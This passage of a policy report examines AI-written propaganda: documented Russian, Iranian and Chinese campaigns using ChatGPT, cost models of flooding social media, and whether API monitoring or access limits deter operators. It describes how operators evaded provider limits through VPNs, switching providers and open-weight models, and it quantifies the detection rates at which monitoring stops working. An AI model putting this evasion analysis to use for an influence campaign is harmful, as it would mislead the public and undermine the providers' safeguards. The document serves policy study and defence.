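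These reports cover only what people do with OpenAI's own models, so the Russians may have produced more propaganda by hand or with another company's model. The Russians also took credit for events they had not caused, so their memos are poor evidence of their success.

The Iranian operation in the same report is the best example of a human-machine team. Its operators invented seven journalists and used ChatGPT to improve long articles and write pitches to editors. About a dozen outlets carried nearly 100 of the articles. Darren Linvill, who studies influence operations at Clemson University, told NPR that AI was more than a shortcut because the writing seemed authentic enough for legitimate outlets to publish. He thought a similar Iranian operation would have struggled a few years earlier. In Musser's formula, L may have been close to zero for these operators, because they could write few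 publishable English articles without help. If so, using a model would have saved them far more than Musser's averages suggest.

The same people also generated batches of social media comments, which got few likes, views or replies. They used ChatGPT for both the comments and the articles, but the articles appeared in publications that already had audiences, including one with nearly 2 million Facebook followers. The follower count doesn't show how many people read the articles, and at least one persona posted in a section of the site Daily Kos where anyone can publish without prior review. Still, across the campaigns it examined, OpenAI found that stories planted in established outlets appeared to reach more people than fake accounts did.

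None of these cases shows whether anyone changed their mind. Tadepalli (2026) argues in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* that the persuasive power measured in experiments has not carried over to the real world. The exposed campaigns are consistent with that, but they are weak evidence for it, because investigators can count posts and shares but have no control group to measure changes in opinion. They would miss a one-point shift like the one from the covert chatbot. A shift that size could decide a close election only if the campaign reached a large share of the voters, and the Chinese campaigns reached almost nobody.

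## Do limits on access prevent this kind of misuse?

CSET aimed its advice at social media platforms more than at OpenAI. GPT-3's writing was so hard to tell from human writing that CSET thought defenders should target the fake accounts spreading propaganda rather than try to determine who or what wrote it. It also expected that China and Russia could run similar systems of their own, which OpenAI's rules would not cover. Buchanan told Axios that open versions of GPT-3 would probably appear in time, "greatly complicating any efforts to lock the technology down."

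### The arithmetic of a flood

At Black Hat, Lohn and Musser worked out what it would take to write 1 percent of Twitter's daily posts, which apparently total 850 million. Renting enough processors for one copy of GPT-3 cost about $50 an hour. The model took 1.5 seconds to write a short post, which cost about 2 cents. Writing 8.5 million posts a day would require about 150 copies of GPT-3 running around the clock, at $65 million a year. If each account posted once an hour, day and night, the campaign would need about 350,000 accounts.

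A government could find $65 million, which is roughly four times the Internet Research Agency's annual budget at its 2016 monthly rate. The accounts are harder to get and maintain, because someone has to register them and keep them looking like people, and an account that posts every hour of the day and night does not. Lohn and Musser concluded that the best hope was to find accounts and networks "spewing too much content."

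Their figures don't include the work of choosing which drafts to post. If someone spent 40 seconds checking each draft, as in the earlier example, 8.5 million posts a day would take about 12,000 people on eight-hour shifts, even if every draft were usable. A campaign of that size would have to skip the human selection that CSET used to get its persuasion results.

A small campaign has neither problem. Generating 80,000 posts, the estimated output of the Internet Research Agency's campaign, would have cost about $1,700 in computing at the 2021 price. Targeting fake accounts also does little to stop the Iranian operators who pitched articles to editors under invented names, and their articles did better than their social media comments.

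"Truth, Lies, and Automation" found that GPT-3 could write usable propaganda, so limits on access could keep that capability from people who could not build such a model, which in 2021 meant nearly everyone. Limits would do less to stop the governments best able to use the model at scale, because they were also the ones best able to do without OpenAI. Limits could matter for those in between, including hired firms and governments with large propaganda operations but no leading AI developers, as long as nobody else gave them a model.

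### From the study to the 2023 report

OpenAI's public response was brief. In *GPT-3 Can Write Disinformation Now—and Dupe Human Readers* (Knight, 2021), a spokesperson called the problem important and said that OpenAI reviewed every production use of GPT-3 before launch and monitored the API for misuse. There is no sign that the CSET study led OpenAI to tighten these rules. OpenAI dropped its waiting list six months later. It had also required users to describe their plans, but eventually replaced this requirement with a faster, more automated sign-up.

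The study's authors did later work with OpenAI. In October 2021, CSET, OpenAI and the Stanford Internet Observatory, which studied abuse of the internet, held a two-day workshop. According to the Stanford Internet Observatory's *Forecasting potential misuses of language models for disinformation campaigns*, the 30 participants included disinformation researchers and machine-learning experts. Lohn took part, as did Connor Leahy, who had once kept his copy of GPT-2 private. The resulting report came out in January 2023, and two of its six authors, Musser and Sedova, had also co-written the CSET study.

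In *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations*, Goldstein, Sastry and colleagues (2023) reasoned from what a propagandist needs. Somebody has to build a capable model, the propagandist has to get access to it and distribute the text, and the audience has to believe it. Someone could intervene at any of these steps. They judged possible measures by their technical and social feasibility, the harm they might do and how much they would help. They endorsed none in particular and said there was no "silver bullet." They noted that the most reliable measure would be not to build large language models at all, but considered this extremely unlikely.

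A company could restrict access to its API in several ways. It could admit only trusted institutions, forbid customers from building apps that let users send the model any prompt they like, screen prompts, or cap how much each user generates. A cap would limit floods of posts but might not stop someone who wanted only a few news articles. One Iranian campaign, for example, placed fewer than 100 articles.

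The main objection in "Truth, Lies, and Automation" is that restricting access poses a collective action problem. Restrictions work only if enough companies adopt them, and each company has a commercial reason not to put its customers through a tiresome review. If a public model is good enough for propaganda, the restrictions will probably help less. Strict limits also concentrate power in a few companies and shut out people with good uses for the models.

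They thought release norms, such as staged release or a safety review before publication, could keep future models from propagandists but would do little about models already public. Open-source developers might also ignore the norms. Targeting fake accounts, as CSET preferred, had weaknesses too. Platforms could require users to prove they are people, but determined operators can often get around existing tests.

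Even so, Goldstein and colleagues thought monitoring could deny propagandists some savings as long as the best API model was much better than the best open one. They cited Musser's cost analysis, which estimates how much better it has to be.

### What monitoring can cost a propagandist

In Musser's model, a company that catches a propagandist closes the account, and the propagandist opens another. The cost to the propagandist depends on P, the cost of each detection, and d, the chance that any one draft leads to detection. Musser assumed that a detection wastes between half an hour and two hours of a worker's time, so at his midpoints P is $6.84. Discarded drafts can also lead to detection, so propagandists are caught more often if they use an unreliable model, which produces more of them.

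Monitoring adds Pd to the cost of each draft. If the only alternative is to pay writers, the operator keeps using the API as long as

(w/(aL) + IC + Pd)/p < w/L

The other symbols mean the same as in Musser's basic condition. Musser found that if three in four drafts are usable (p = 0.75), full deterrence requires a detection rate of about 4 percent per output, with an interval from 0.9 to 12 percent. At 4 percent, the operator would lose an account about every 25 drafts.

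The result changes a lot if the operator can download an open-weight model instead. Let p1 be the share of usable drafts from the API model and p2 the lower share from the open-weight one. If computing costs are the same for both, the operator switches once

Pd > (w/(aL) + IC)(p1 − p2)/p2

The right-hand side is the cost of making and checking a draft, multiplied by the API model's percentage advantage in reliability. If the open-weight model is 90 percent as reliable, that advantage is about 11 percent, and 11 percent of about 7 cents is less than a cent per draft. The following figures are this report's calculations from Musser's midpoints, with p1 at 0.75, not his own estimates.

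| Operator's alternative | Cost per usable post | Detection rate that makes the operator switch | Most that monitoring can add to a campaign of 10 million posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human writers | $0.36 | 3% of drafts | $2.7 million |
| Open-weight model, 90% as reliable | $0.10 | 0.12% of drafts | $0.1 million |

Without monitoring, a usable post from the API model costs the operator about $0.09. Monitoring can add about $0.27 per post if the alternative is a human writer, but only about $0.01 if it is a slightly worse open-weight model. Beyond that point, better detection adds no further cost because the operator will already have switched to the alternative. Musser's own estimate of the total added cost in the open-weight case, averaged over his ranges, is under $250,000.

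Musser's P covers only the time needed to regain access. Detection can also lead to a public report naming a covert operation's fake journalists, which could cost the operation far more. A higher P would make an operator with a good alternative switch to it at a lower detection rate, but it would not raise the most that monitoring can cost that operator. An operator who put the cost of exposure at $10,000 would prefer the open-weight model if it expected even one detection in 1.3 million drafts.

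Setting up an open-weight model takes some effort and money, so small campaigns may still prefer the API. Musser considered a propagandist who could spend $600 fine-tuning an open-weight model to match an API model with a detection rate of 0.1 percent. This would pay off only for campaigns of more than about 130,000 outputs. He found that training a model from scratch, at roughly GPT-3's cost of $4.6 million, would make sense only above about 410 million outputs. CSET was probably right that China and Russia could build their own GPT-3, but they have little financial reason to build one for propaganda if they can download something nearly as good.

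### Structured access and open release

In 2022, the researcher Toby Shevlane made the case for APIs under the name "structured access." He argued that a developer should control how people interact with a model instead of giving them a copy, so that they can use it but can't modify it or remove its safeguards. The developer can also change the rules as it learns about new kinds of misuse.

In June 2021, weeks after the CSET study came out, Leahy made the opposite case for EleutherAI, a volunteer group he had co-founded to build an open equivalent of GPT-3. He argued that safety researchers outside the big companies needed large models whose internals they could study, and that withholding a model would mainly hold back people with little money, since well-funded groups could already build their own. His argument agrees with CSET's about governments. It is less persuasive about the middle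 group, who also had little money for training models and could download whatever EleutherAI published.

In 2024 Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues proposed judging open models by their "marginal risk," meaning the harm they add beyond what people could already do with closed models or older technology. They found that existing research was mostly insufficient to establish that risk. The marginal risk depends heavily on what the model is compared with. By Musser's figures, a fairly reliable open-weight model is worth about 25 cents per post to someone who would otherwise pay writers, but about a cent to someone who already has a model nearly as good.

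The test is right for a single decision, but like OpenAI's argument for releasing the full GPT-2, it can fail to account for how small steps add up. It also makes nearly everything depend on the first open model good enough for propaganda, which people might not recognize at the time.

Operators have since gotten around several kinds of limits. OpenAI does not allow access from Russia, but according to Bot Mutiny, the Russians behind the Latin American operation got in through VPNs, services that hide a user's location. OpenAI had reported that August that another group did the same. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) wrote in *OpenAI bans Russian ChatGPT accounts used to spread pro-Kremlin content* that this second group had promoted a think tank whose listed researchers included people who denied any affiliation with it.

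Some operators also switch AI providers. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) linked an operation Anthropic exposed that year to the people behind one OpenAI had disrupted in 2024. In September 2025, the security company Recorded Future reported that a Russian network of fake news sites was running open-weight models itself, so no AI company could cut off its access by closing an account.

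It is harder to explain why so many others stayed with ChatGPT, where OpenAI could monitor them. Musser suggested that propagandists may settle for whatever method is easiest to adopt rather than look for the cheapest, even when that is "economically irrational." Many of the exposed campaigns were also small enough that the API may have been the cheaper choice. Both explanations would make monitoring more useful than it appears from the table. But the sample is skewed, because OpenAI can see only the operators who use its models.

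An API also lets its owner observe an operation, a benefit that the cost model leaves out. For example, OpenAI could read the reports the Russians wrote to their superiors, which described their front organization and what they believed they had achieved. OpenAI couldn't have read them if the Russians had used a downloaded model. Monitoring may be the best argument for using API access against propagandists, though it works only on people who don't expect to be watched or don't care.

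OpenAI no longer treats persuasion as a reason to hold a model back. Its Preparedness Framework lists the dangerous abilities the company tests for and the safeguards each requires before release. The first version, from 2023, included persuasion. OpenAI removed it in the April 2025 version, leaving the problem to usage rules, such as limits on political campaigning, and to investigations of misuse. This approach is reasonable if distribution is what limits propagandists. But both measures depend on the company running the model, so they offer little protection once its weights are public.

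### The restricted releases of 2026

Governments and companies restricted powerful models in 2026 because of the risk of hacking rather than influence operations. In April, Anthropic announced that its model Mythos had advanced cybersecurity abilities. According to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, this announcement prompted the executive order that President Trump signed on June 2. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, asks developers to give the government access to "covered frontier models" for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify, using a classified test of their "advanced cyber capabilities." The order does not mention persuasion or influence operations.

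It describes the arrangement as voluntary, with no licensing requirement. Ten days later, the Commerce Department used export controls against Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, and the public lost access to them. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) also linked this step to cyber capabilities. Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, criticized the government's letter for setting no standard and relying on contested technical facts. On June 26, at the government's request, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to only a small group of partners. The administration approved a broad launch in July.

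The Center for American Progress, a think tank critical of the administration, calls the result licensing in all but name. The details are still secret, including which models the framework covers (Conner, 2026, *The Many Open Questions*). The unpublished criteria could cover more than hacking, but nothing made public suggests that they cover propaganda.

Delaying access to a model makes more sense as a defense against hacking than against propaganda. If a model can find flaws in software, a month's head start lets defenders find and repair some of them before attackers get the same tool. When OpenAI held back GPT-2, researchers gained time to study the problem of propaganda, but no amount of study could have kept an audience from believing false stories in the way a patch fixes a software flaw. Propagandists also have less need for the newest model. Musser estimates that a model that writes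 a usable post a quarter of the time already saves them money.

Open-weight models are also harder for the government to restrict. Thorlin (2026), in *The Supreme Court’s Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet*, argues that a series of rulings has left the federal government little room to regulate these models. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, thinks export controls can still work at the right chokepoints. But restricting later models would not stop a propagandist from using a good enough copy they already have.
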